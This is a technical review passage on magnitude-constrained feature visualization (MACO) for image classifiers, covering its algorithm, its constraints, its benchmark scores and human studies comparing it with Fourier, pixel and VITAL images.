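Setting every fine wave to zero, as Bladon and Bent did, excludes fine detail as well as noise. Magnitude-constrained optimization (MACO) instead fixes each wave's strength at its average across photographs and optimizes only the phases.

In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) developed MACO because the scaled Fourier basis no longer kept noise out of images made for newer classifiers. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, they used that basis to make ten images that maximized the class's logit in a vision transformer. On average, these images had far more energy at high frequencies than ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues did not see this excess with the older networks LeNet and VGG.

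The MACO paper suggests that boosting the low frequencies stops working in very deep networks, and that fine noise eventually gets through however many random transformations the program applies. This is plausible, because the scaling slows fine waves without stopping them. But the measurement shows only that the excess exists, not its cause. A steeper scaling might also reduce it. Serre Lab's *Horama*, the PyTorch library that accompanies the paper, sets the decay power of its Fourier method to 1.5 by default. In a 224-pixel image, Adam would then move the finest horizontal waves about 1,200 times more slowly than the coarsest, instead of 112 times.

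### The algorithm

MACO writes each Fourier coefficient in terms of its magnitude r and its phase φ:

X(k,l) = r(k,l) e^(iφ(k,l)).

1. Average the Fourier magnitudes of many photographs, such as those in ImageNet, to obtain r. This is necessary only once.
2. Draw every phase at random between −π and π.
3. Apply the inverse Fourier transform to obtain an image.
4. Add uniform noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to the pixels, cut out a random crop that averages 25 percent of the image's size, and resize it for the network.
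5. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the phases and update them.

The program repeats steps 3 to 5 for 256 iterations using NAdam, a variant of Adam with a different form of momentum, at a learning rate of 1.0. The two coefficients in each mirrored pair have opposite phases, so a 512 × 512 image has 131,070 free phases per colour channel, about half the number of pixels.

The chain rule shows what the optimizer can do with them. Let |G| and γ be the magnitude and phase of some wave in the pixel gradient. The gradient with respect to the phase φ of the same wave in the image is proportional to

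r |G| sin(γ − φ).

Ascent therefore turns φ towards γ, which shifts the wave until it lines up with the gradient. MACO discards the remaining part of the gradient, |G| cos(γ − φ), which would make the wave stronger or weaker.

Turning the phase of a wave with magnitude r by a small angle changes the image by r times that angle, so plain gradient ascent moves each wave in proportion to r². Since r falls roughly as 1/f, where f is the wave's frequency, MACO has about the same preconditioner as the scaled Fourier basis. With NAdam, however, fine waves can align about as quickly as coarse ones. At a learning rate of 1.0, a phase with a steady gradient turns by about one radian per step, or a sixth of a cycle, whatever its frequency. No phase is more than half a cycle from its target, so any wave can line up within about four steps, although the target moves as the image changes. The fixed magnitudes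 of the fine waves limit fine detail in MACO.

The random crops also limit fine detail. If the crop size is a share of the image's width, a typical crop from a 512-pixel image is 128 pixels wide and is enlarged 1.75 times to fit a 224-pixel network input. Stripes that repeat every two pixels in the image then repeat every 3.5 pixels at the input, so the network never receives the finest pattern its input could hold. Some of the smoothness of MACO images may therefore come from the crops rather than the magnitudes.

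How much the crops contribute depends on the software. DEEL-AI's *Modern Feature Visualization (MaCo)* documents Xplique's version of MACO. Xplique is the TensorFlow library that Fel and colleagues used for the older methods in their comparisons.

| Version | Steps | Image width | Crop size | Crops per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fel and colleagues, published algorithm | 256 | 512 pixels | 25 percent on average | 1 |
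| DEEL-AI, Xplique defaults | 256 | 512 pixels | 50 percent, falling to 5 percent | 32 |
| Serre Lab, Horama defaults | 1,000 | 1,000 pixels | 20 to 25 percent | 6 |

In Horama the crops are 200 to 250 pixels wide, so a network with 224-pixel inputs receives them at almost their original size. Xplique's last crops are about 26 pixels wide and have to be enlarged almost ninefold.

### The case for phase

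Fel and colleagues justify optimizing the phases with research on human vision, which they summarize as showing that people recognize objects by phase rather than magnitude. The best-known demonstration swaps the phases of two pictures, and each new image generally resembles the picture that supplied its phases. *Amplitude swapping*, a documentation page for the image-processing package ImagePhaseCongruency, shows this with a lighthouse and a mandrill. The paper it refers to, Oppenheim and Lim's *The Importance of Phase in Signals* (1981), shows that speech and crystal structures also remain intelligible when reconstructed from phase alone.

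An earlier experiment, described in *Phase in Speech and Pictures*, comes closer to MACO. Oppenheim and colleagues blurred a picture with a filter that left its phases unchanged, then restored it by combining those phases with magnitudes averaged over many images. They thought this was probably better than setting every magnitude to 1.

In that experiment, though, the phases came from a real picture. MACO starts from random phases, which produce only the cloudy noise described earlier when combined with natural magnitudes. The claim in the MACO paper's abstract that the magnitude constraint keeps the images in the space of natural images is therefore too strong. The main text says more accurately that the image is plausible in the frequency domain at every step.

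Phase is not always decisive. If every wave in an image has phase zero, the phases contain no information about it, and setting all the magnitudes to 1 leaves a single bright point, as Oppenheim and colleagues note. ImagePhaseCongruency describes a more practical exception. Some textures concentrate their energy in a few frequencies, and the magnitudes can dominate after swapping the phases of two such images. This matters for feature visualization because many units respond to textures. Fel and colleagues cite five papers in support of phase, but the title of one, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), describes rapid scene categorization as "an amplitude-based process".

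MACO requires both the network and the viewer to be sensitive to phase. *The Role of Frequency in Shaping Features from Artificial Vision Models* (2024) tested the network's sensitivity by mixing the phases of 5,000 ImageNet images and measuring how well classifiers still performed. The better a model performed on ordinary images, the more it relied on phase, and transformers relied on it more than convolutional networks did. Better models also made more use of low frequencies, so the excess fine detail in the transformer's optimized images does not necessarily mean that the network depends on fine detail in photographs.

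### What fixed magnitudes exclude and allow

MACO fixes the magnitude of each wave, so optimization cannot produce strong high-frequency waves however many steps it runs, whereas the scaled Fourier basis only delays them. With 1/f magnitudes, a wave of frequency 100 always has 1 percent of the magnitude of a wave of frequency 1.

Fixing the magnitudes prevents too little fine detail as well as too much. Even if a unit responds best to a smooth patch of colour, the image must contain the usual amount of fine detail somewhere. If a wave has no effect on the unit, the objective doesn't favour any phase for it, so its position is arbitrary. Some of the texture in a MACO image may therefore be unrelated to what the unit responds to.

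The magnitudes also fix the image's overall contrast, so the image cannot be blank. It cannot be a pure grating, with regular stripes across the whole image, because a grating has all its energy at one frequency. As a rough estimate, if r falls exactly as 1/f in a 512-pixel image, a wave with eight cycles across the width holds only 0.08 percent of the contrast energy, the total squared deviation from average brightness. All the waves that vary only from left to right together hold 8.6 percent, so the image cannot be a single vertical edge running from top to bottom either. Strictly speaking, the constraint excludes almost every photograph, since each has its own magnitudes. A picture of a fence, for example, has strong waves at the spacing of the slats.

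Even with fixed magnitudes, the phases can change where in the image the energy goes. For example, waves that repeat every 11 to 23 pixels, with stripes within 15 degrees of vertical, hold about 1.9 percent of the contrast energy. Spread evenly over the image, they are faint, with a standard deviation 14 percent of the image's own. But if their phases align so that they reinforce each other in one patch 64 pixels wide and cancel elsewhere, the stripes in that patch have slightly more contrast than the image as a whole. Optimization can therefore still produce a striped patch for a unit that detects stripes, but it can't fill the image with strong stripes.

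Noise can gather in the same way. The octave from 128 to 256 cycles, which contains most of the finest detail, holds about 11 percent of the energy. If all of that energy were concentrated in a 64-pixel patch, the octave's standard deviation there would be 2.7 times that of the whole image. MACO therefore limits the total fine noise but does not guarantee that any particular area is free of it. The constraint also does not apply to the crops that the network receives, which can contain much more or much less fine detail than the full image.

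Fixed magnitudes do not keep pixel values in the valid range. If all the phases were zero, every wave would peak at the same pixel, which would be about 290 standard deviations brighter than the average. Optimized phases are unlikely to be this extreme, but a program still needs to limit the values. Clipping them or passing them through a sigmoid alters the magnitudes, so the finished image may match the average spectrum only approximately.

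Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a realistic image may not be a good explanation. To show what a network has learned, including spurious features, a visualization may have to depart from the spectrum of natural images. For example, a classifier might recognize a class by a faint regular pattern that one camera left in all the training photographs. If the unit that detects this pattern responds strongly only when the pattern covers the whole image, MACO cannot show the pattern at full strength.

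As with CPPNs, an experimenter can check whether the constraint suppressed a pattern by continuing to optimize the finished image in the scaled Fourier basis. If some waves grow far beyond their usual strength in natural images and the activation rises with them, the constraint was limiting them. These waves could still be ordinary fine noise, so the next step would be to add the pattern they form to photographs of other classes and see whether the classifier's prediction changes.

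### Colour

The paper's equations describe a single grid of values, and Xplique's documentation does not explain how the program handles colour. The choice matters because the magnitudes of the red, green and blue channels do not determine how the channels are correlated. The covariance of red and green over the image is proportional to

Σ r_R r_G cos(φ_R − φ_G), summed over all waves except the average brightness,

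where r_R and φ_R are the magnitude and phase of a wave in the red channel, and r_G and φ_G those in the green.

If the program drew separate random phases for red, green and blue, the cosines of the phase differences between channels would average about zero, so the channels would be almost uncorrelated. In photographs, the correlation between red and green is about 0.9. The starting image would be a cloud of rainbow colours, and the optimizer would have to align the phases of the three channels to produce even a grey object.

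Measuring the magnitudes along decorrelated colour axes avoids this problem. Random phases then give roughly uncorrelated variables, and a matrix like Lucid's turns them into red, green and blue with natural correlations. The magnitudes would also fix how much colour contrast the image contains. With Lucid's covariances, about 9 percent of the variance would be in the two colour contrasts, whether the unit responds most strongly to saturated colours or ignores colour altogether.

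In the paper's appendix, Fel and colleagues report "phantom objects" in images for a vision transformer and attribute them to hue invariance, meaning that the network responds similarly whatever an object's hue. They suggest that it learned this from the altered copies of photographs commonly used in training. The fixed colour magnitudes could also make such phantoms more visible, because they require colour contrast that a hue-invariant network would leave in arbitrary places.

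### A transparency map from the gradients

The opacity channel of 2018 adds variables to the optimization and a term to the objective. MACO obtains a similar map from numbers that the program computes anyway. Backpropagation has to calculate the gradient for every pixel before it can reach the phases, so at each step the program adds the absolute values of these pixel gradients to a running total:

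α ← α + |∇J(x)|.

At the end, areas with a high total become opaque and areas with a low total become transparent. Fel and colleagues compare this to SmoothGrad, which averages a network's gradients over noisy copies of a picture to show which pixels matter. Unlike the opacity channel, the map doesn't affect the image, so a viewer can apply or remove it afterwards.

A pixel's gradient measures how much the activation would change if the pixel changed, not how much the pixel contributes to the activation. The total also includes gradients from the first steps, when the image was still a random, cloud-like pattern, and it depends on how often the crops include each pixel. If the program places crops a quarter of the image's width at random positions inside the image, a pixel in the centre falls within five times as many of them as a pixel at the same height but 5 percent of the width from the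 left edge. The centre would look more important even if the network treated all positions alike. Dividing each pixel's total by the number of crops that included it would correct this.

### Inversion, concepts and an empty image

MACO works with any differentiable objective. In feature inversion, the objective rewards an image for producing activations at a given layer similar to those of a chosen photograph, so the result suggests what information has survived up to that layer. Fel and colleagues did this for the penultimate layer of a vision transformer. But the magnitudes are still an average over many photographs, so the inversion of a blurred photograph would contain a normal amount of fine detail even if the layer had stored none.

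MACO has also been combined with CRAFT, which breaks a layer's activations down into a few recurring directions called concepts. For each concept, MACO makes an image whose activations point as closely as possible in that direction. Serre Lab's *LENS Project* website shows the ten most important concepts for each ImageNet class in the classifier ResNet50. Visitors can compare each generated image with crops of photographs that activate the same concept, which makes it harder to read too much into the generated image.

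Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, used MACO to make an image that activates a classifier as little as possible. They were studying tests of attribution maps, which mark the pixels most important for a prediction. A common test replaces those pixels with a supposedly neutral filler, such as black, and measures how far the class score falls. They found that the ranking of attribution methods depended heavily on the filler, and that for most common fillers, classifiers confidently assigned a class to an image made of nothing else. They therefore optimized the phases to bring all the activations in the penultimate layer as close to zero as possible. Because the fixed magnitudes rule out a blank image, the optimizer has to find a pattern with normal contrast that activates almost no features. The images differed greatly between models.

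*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) uses MACO to help explain a classifier's predictions in words. The method finds the six neurons that contribute most to the prediction for a photograph, runs MACO for 512 steps to maximize the sum of their activations, and uses CLIP to choose phrases that match the resulting image. For one photograph of a cat on cushions, it gave "whisker spots", while an older method that describes the whole picture gave "cushions".

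Yamauchi and colleagues noticed that MACO tends to repeat the same pattern across the image. The random crops probably encourage this, because each crop has to excite the neurons by itself. To reduce the repetition, they cut six patches from each finished image, each 25 to 30 percent of the image's width, and averaged the patches' similarities to each phrase.

They also tested, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, whether the classifier predicted the same class for the generated image as for the photograph. ResNet-50 did so for 92 percent of the images, but a vision transformer did so for only 11 percent. They then replaced the neurons with features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the activations so that only a few of many features are active at once. The transformer's rate rose to 99 percent, while ResNet-50's fell to 83 percent. All these images had the same fixed magnitudes,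 so the transformer's poor result came from the choice of neurons to maximize, and a natural spectrum could not correct it.

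## Do these images score better and help people?

Most comparisons between parameterizations are based on how the images look. Fel and colleagues published three numerical scores and an experiment with people along with MACO, which fixes Fourier magnitudes and optimizes only phases. Other researchers had already tested whether Fourier-based images help people predict what a unit responds to, and later work added more measures.

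### Scores for class images

Fel and colleagues computed each score from 500 images, each of which maximized the logit of one ImageNet class. They did this for two vision transformers, FlexiViT and ViT, and for the convolutional network ResNetV2.

Their plausibility score is the distance between an image's activations in the network's intermediate layers and those of photographs of the same class. The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) compares whole sets of images. If m₁ and C₁ are the mean and covariance of a classifier's activations for the generated images, and m₂ and C₂ those for photographs, it equals

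|m₁ − m₂|² + Tr(C₁ + C₂ − 2(C₁C₂)^½),

where Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. For both scores, lower means closer to photographs. The transfer score is the share of images that another classifier assigns to the intended class, so higher is better. The table averages it over the six classifiers in the test.

| Network | Score | MACO | Fourier | Pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlexiViT | Plausibility | 1473 | 1815 | 1866 |
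| | FID | 230.68 | 250.25 | 247.12 |
| | Transfer | 81% | 40% | – |
| ViT | Plausibility | 1097 | 1817 | 1920 |
| | FID | 241.68 | 257.81 | 268.59 |
| | Transfer | 64% | 40% | – |
| ResNetV2 | Plausibility | 1248 | 1837 | 1933 |
| | FID | 312.66 | 318.15 | 346.41 |
| | Transfer | 91% | 38% | – |

The Fourier and pixel images went through the same ten random transformations, so this is one of the few measured comparisons between the two parameterizations. Fourier images are only 3 to 5 percent better on plausibility, and on FlexiViT the pixel images have the lower (better) FID. The pixel method follows a 2015 procedure that blurs the image at every step, which may already have removed some of the noise that the Fourier basis suppresses. Olah and colleagues developed their recipe for GoogLeNet, which is not one of the three networks tested.

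MACO has the best score in every row, but every FID is above 230, and two sets with identical statistics would score zero. Part of that distance comes from the small sample, because 500 images cannot determine a covariance matrix for the 2,048 values in the Inception v3 layer that FID normally uses. The clearest difference is in transfer, where MACO's rates are roughly 1.6 to 2.4 times those of the Fourier images. An image that another classifier recognizes is unlikely to be noise that excites only one network. A low rate is harder to interpret, because an image that correctly showed a peculiarity of one network would also transfer badly.

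### How much comes from crops and noise

MACO and the Fourier method also used different random transformations. MACO used only crops and added noise, whereas the Fourier method used Lucid's ten. An ablation on FlexiViT helps separate the effects. Fel and colleagues removed MACO's components one after another, so each MACO row in the table also lacks everything removed in the rows above it.

| Version | Plausibility | FID | Class logit |
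|---|---|---|---|
| MACO, complete | 571.7 | 211.0 | 5.12 |
| Without the transparency map | 617.9 | 208.1 | 5.05 |
| Without crops | 680.1 | 299.2 | 8.18 |
| Without noise | 707.3 | 324.5 | 11.7 |
| Fourier, complete | 673.3 | 259.0 | 3.22 |
| Fourier, without transformations | 735.9 | 312.5 | 12.4 |

These values are on a different scale from those in the main comparison, where MACO's plausibility on FlexiViT was 1473, so only the differences within this table are meaningful.

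The complete version of MACO leads the Fourier method by about 102 points on plausibility. The transparency map accounts for 46 of them, although it only hides parts of the finished image and the Fourier images had no such map. Running both methods without their transformations (crops and noise) removes another 27 points, leaving a lead of 29. On FID, MACO's lead of 48 becomes a deficit of 12. Fixing the magnitudes improves plausibility somewhat by itself, but the FID advantage depends on the transformations.

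The last column of the table shows the logit, which the optimization was meant to increase. It is highest for the two versions without transformations, which have the worst realism scores. The constraint itself lowers the logit only slightly, from 12.4 to 11.7. The transformations lower it much more, especially the ten used for the Fourier images.

### Can people predict what a unit responds to?

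In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested images made with Lucid and the settings of the 2017 article. Participants looked at nine images that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and nine that activated it very little, then chose which of two new photographs would activate the channel more.

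Ten experts were right 82 percent of the time with optimized images, compared with close to 50 percent without examples. With ImageNet photographs, they were right 92 percent of the time, and were faster and more confident. In a second experiment, 23 people were right 72 percent of the time with optimized images and 91 percent with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and channels hand-picked for their clear visualizations gave only slightly better results than random ones.

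Photographs had an advantage in this task because participants had to judge other photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that explanations are mostly needed for natural inputs. The usual argument for optimized images, though, is that they separate what causes an activation from what merely accompanies it, such as a dog's eyes from the rest of its face.

*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) tested whether optimized images help people identify what causes a unit to activate. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a different part covered by a square in the average colour of the pixels beneath it, and chose the version they thought would activate the unit more. Each group of fifty online participants saw a different kind of example, or none. Accuracy was 60 percent without examples,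 about 68 percent with optimized images, and 66 to 67 percent with photographs, a mixture of both, or photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. The optimized images helped, but had no clear advantage over the other kinds of example.

The same result held for networks other than GoogLeNet. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units from nine networks. Photographs helped people more than optimized images did for every network. Optimized images for a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial examples were significantly more helpful than those for the ordinary ResNet-50.

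The easy version of the task used the ImageNet photographs with the most extreme activations. For two networks, Zimmermann and colleagues also tested a harder version, taking the strongly activating photograph from around the 99th percentile and choosing a correspondingly less extreme weakly activating one. Accuracy with optimized images fell almost to chance. It also dropped sharply when the examples were photographs, so part of the problem is that a unit's strongest responses are a poor guide to its more ordinary ones.

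#### The MACO experiment

Fel and colleagues adapted the task with the partly covered photographs to class logits in VGG16, ResNet50 and ViT. They analysed answers from 174 people, after excluding 17 who had performed significantly below chance. Each person answered 57 questions about 19 classes. One group had Fourier images to help them, another had MACO images with the transparency map, a third had MACO images without it, and a fourth had no such images.

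Compared with no images, MACO raised the log-odds of a right answer (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong answers) by 0.69 with the transparency map and by 0.92 without it. Both versions were also significantly better than the Fourier images, by 0.43 and 0.66 respectively. For someone who would be right 60 percent of the time without images, these estimates correspond to about 75 percent with the map and 79 percent without it. The difference between the two versions was not significant, so there is no evidence that the map helped.

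Performance with Fourier images did not differ significantly from performance with no images. Subtracting the published differences gives an estimated benefit of 0.26, which would raise a score of 60 percent to about 66 percent. That is close to the rise from 60 to 68 percent in the 2021 experiment. The two studies are therefore less contradictory than they first appear, and the later one does not show that Fourier images are useless.

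A change to the task may also have affected the result. In a pilot with the original placement of the squares, people without any images were right 83 percent of the time, because one square often covered only background. Fel and colleagues therefore put that square on another object, or on a different part of the same object. A participant who recognized broccoli in the MACO image then knew which object mattered, but the word "broccoli" might have helped just as much. The experiment had no group that saw class names or photographs, so it does not show that MACO overcame the advantage of photographs found in 2020. It also had no group that saw images optimized on pixels, and neither did the three earlier studies.

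#### Starting from a photograph

*Feature Accentuation* (2024) instead explains one photograph at a time. It starts the optimization from that photograph and penalizes changes to an early layer's activations, in order to exaggerate whatever the unit already responds to in the picture.

The paper's experiment deliberately used photographs that activated a unit strongly but had little in common with its top example. Across 50 GoogLeNet units and 298 participants, accuracy was 50.3 percent without an explanation, 55.9 percent with the top ImageNet example and 58.4 percent with the accentuated photograph. The paper reports a significant benefit, but the accentuated photograph beat the top example by only 2.5 points, with standard errors of about 5 points.

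In the same paper's visual comparison of parameterizations, the scaled Fourier basis looked best. Optimizing pixels added adversarial noise. Both Fourier and MACO variables produced meaningful changes, but the MACO results were slightly noisier and had less contrast. MACO took its magnitudes from the starting photograph in this comparison, so it could move existing detail but could not strengthen any wave, a severe restriction when the goal is to exaggerate something.

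### Matching photographs instead of maximizing activation

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) replaces the objective of activating a unit as strongly as possible. It makes the distribution of activations in each channel resemble the distribution for a set of reference photographs, normally 50 from the class.

Suppose a channel has the values 9, 0, 8 and 7 at four positions in the generated image, and the sorted values for the reference photographs average 6, 2, 1 and 0. The program pairs the values by rank, so the targets for the four positions are 6, 0, 2 and 1. The loss is the mean squared difference between the values and their targets. Ordinary maximization would reward the image for having the same pattern in three places, whereas this loss lowers the channel's values most at the second and third copies.

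They compared the method with Fourier and MACO images on five networks, computing the FID from ResNet50's activations. They also classified the images with a CLIP model that had played no part in the optimization. CLIP correctly classified 65 to 71 percent of real photographs.

| Network | FID: Fourier | FID: MACO | FID: VITAL | CLIP: Fourier | CLIP: MACO | CLIP: VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
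| ResNet50 | 422 | 361 | 59 | 6.7% | 12.9% | 66.6% |
| ConvNeXt | 454 | 370 | 89 | 2.8% | 7.2% | 63.5% |
| DenseNet121 | 410 | 419 | 79 | 4.9% | 9.3% | 58.7% |
| ViT-L-16 | 448 | 372 | 128 | 1.7% | 3.9% | 68.2% |
| ViT-L-32 | 332 | 281 | 174 | 10.3% | 17.5% | 56.0% |

The Fourier images in this comparison used the same crops and noise as MACO, so it tests the effect of fixed magnitudes better than the original paper's main comparison does. MACO still had a higher CLIP score on every network and a lower FID on four of the five. However, both methods used a learning rate of 1.0, which is reasonable for phases, since they are angles, but is 20 times the rate in the published Fourier recipe. This may have put the Fourier images at a disadvantage.

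Fourier images did better on some other measures. DenseNet121 assigned 15.5 percent of its own Fourier images to the intended class, compared with 9.2 percent of its MACO images. For 90 intermediate units of ResNet50, Görgün and colleagues estimated how often a generated image activated the unit more strongly than one of the 50 photographs that activate it most. The estimates were about 31 percent for Fourier, 26 percent for MACO and 56 percent for VITAL. Surprisingly, the Fourier and MACO images usually activated a unit less than these photographs did, even though they were made to maximize it, which again suggests that the settings did not suit the older methods.

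When the researchers enlarged the MACO images from 224 to 1,024 pixels, the share that ResNet50 itself classified correctly fell from 29 to 2 percent, yet they found the larger images easier to read.

#### What the user studies measured

In the main user study, 58 people rated how well class images matched a word and how well images of intermediate units matched photographs that activate those units. They also described images in their own words. VITAL did best on all three tasks. The free descriptions are the strongest evidence, because participants did not know the answer beforehand. The comparison with activating photographs is less informative, because VITAL uses such photographs to make its images.

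A second study, with 42 people, used multiple-choice questions like those in the MACO experiment. For class images, accuracy was 100 percent with VITAL, 93 percent with MACO and 90 percent with Fourier. For intermediate units, it was 95, 89 and 87 percent. The study covered only four classes and nine intermediate units. If each method received 42 answers for the classes and 126 for the intermediate units, which would fit the percentages, MACO beat Fourier by one answer on the classes and two on the intermediate units. The study had no group without images, so it is unclear how much any of the methods helped.

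#### Information from the reference photographs

VITAL's images can contain things the network does not use. Suppose a classifier recognizes buses only by their wheels. Its channels may still respond to windows, so matching all the activations for bus photographs would put windows in the picture. VITAL reduces this problem for intermediate units by weighting each activation by its estimated relevance to the unit, but its standard class images do not use these weights.

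Görgün and colleagues show the effect of the weights on images for the mushroom class "agaric". The ordinary image contains a whole mushroom, while the weighted one mainly shows the cap and the colour of its spores. They describe this as a trade-off between making an image easy for people to understand and keeping it true to the network's reasoning.

They also added photographs of other classes to the reference set for ResNet50. With 20 such photographs, CLIP's accuracy fell from 66.6 to 47.3 percent, so the content of the images depends on the references. ResNet50's own accuracy stayed at 99.9 percent, so one can't tell from a classifier's agreement with its own visualization whether outside information has changed the image.

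### Realism is not faithfulness

Plausibility, FID and CLIP accuracy all measure realism, or how closely an image resembles photographs. Faithfulness is whether the image correctly shows what the unit responds to. A program that returned a random photograph of the class without using the network would score very well on realism, but its output would contain no information about the network. Conversely, a faithful image may look quite unnatural, like the faint camera pattern described earlier.

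An image can strongly activate a unit without showing what the unit responds to in photographs. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues added a small circuit to GoogLeNet that distinguishes photographs from images being optimized. A unit could then respond to feathers in photographs while its visualization showed a doughnut. Doing this for the whole last layer lowered the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent.

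They then looked for a similar mismatch in the unmodified network. For each layer, they correlated the activations for a class visualization with those for photographs of the class, scaling the results so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and photographs of different classes score 0. The visualizations scored close to 0 through about the first two-thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only after that. They activated the right class, but largely through different intermediate activations from those that photographs produce.

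An ordinary photograph passes this test, so the test can expose a bad explanation but cannot prove that an explanation is good. *Feature Accentuation* applied a similar test and found that its images resembled photographs of the class more closely than those photographs resembled one another. This is partly because each image starts as a photograph and the penalty preserves its early activations. The result supports the claim that the method stays close to normal processing, but it does not show that the changes made to the photograph are the right explanation.

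No parameterization can guarantee that feature visualizations help people predict a unit's activation on other images. Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, even knowing the exact images with the highest and lowest activation doesn't guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint. If a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, always guessing 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. For any way of predicting activations from those two images, there is a network with the same two extremes for which some prediction is wrong by at least 0.5. The theorem is about the worst case. People did better than chance in several of the experiments above, so real units are often more predictable than the worst case.

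### Tests on real neurons

Neuroscientists also use feature visualization, and *Don't trust your eyes* cites 2019 work by Walker, Bashivan, Ponce and their colleagues. Researchers can test an image on a biological neuron without judging whether the image looks natural. They fit a model to the neuron's recorded responses, optimize an image on the model, and then measure how strongly the neuron responds to that image. If fine noise excites only the model, the neuron will respond less strongly than the model predicts.

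Shinkle and Lescroart ran this kind of test on whole brain regions in the brain-scanning experiment described earlier, but all their images came from the same parameterization. Bladon and Bent did not test their face images this way.

To compare parameterizations, an experimenter could make pixel, Fourier and MACO images from one model of the same neuron and present them in random order. The images should have equal contrast, because many visual neurons respond more strongly to any pattern at higher contrast. If a smoother image had a lower predicted response than the pixel image but a higher measured one, that would be good evidence that the parameterization had removed detail that raised the model's prediction but not the neuron's response. If the pixel image produced the higher measured response, the neuron would be responding to some of its fine detail.
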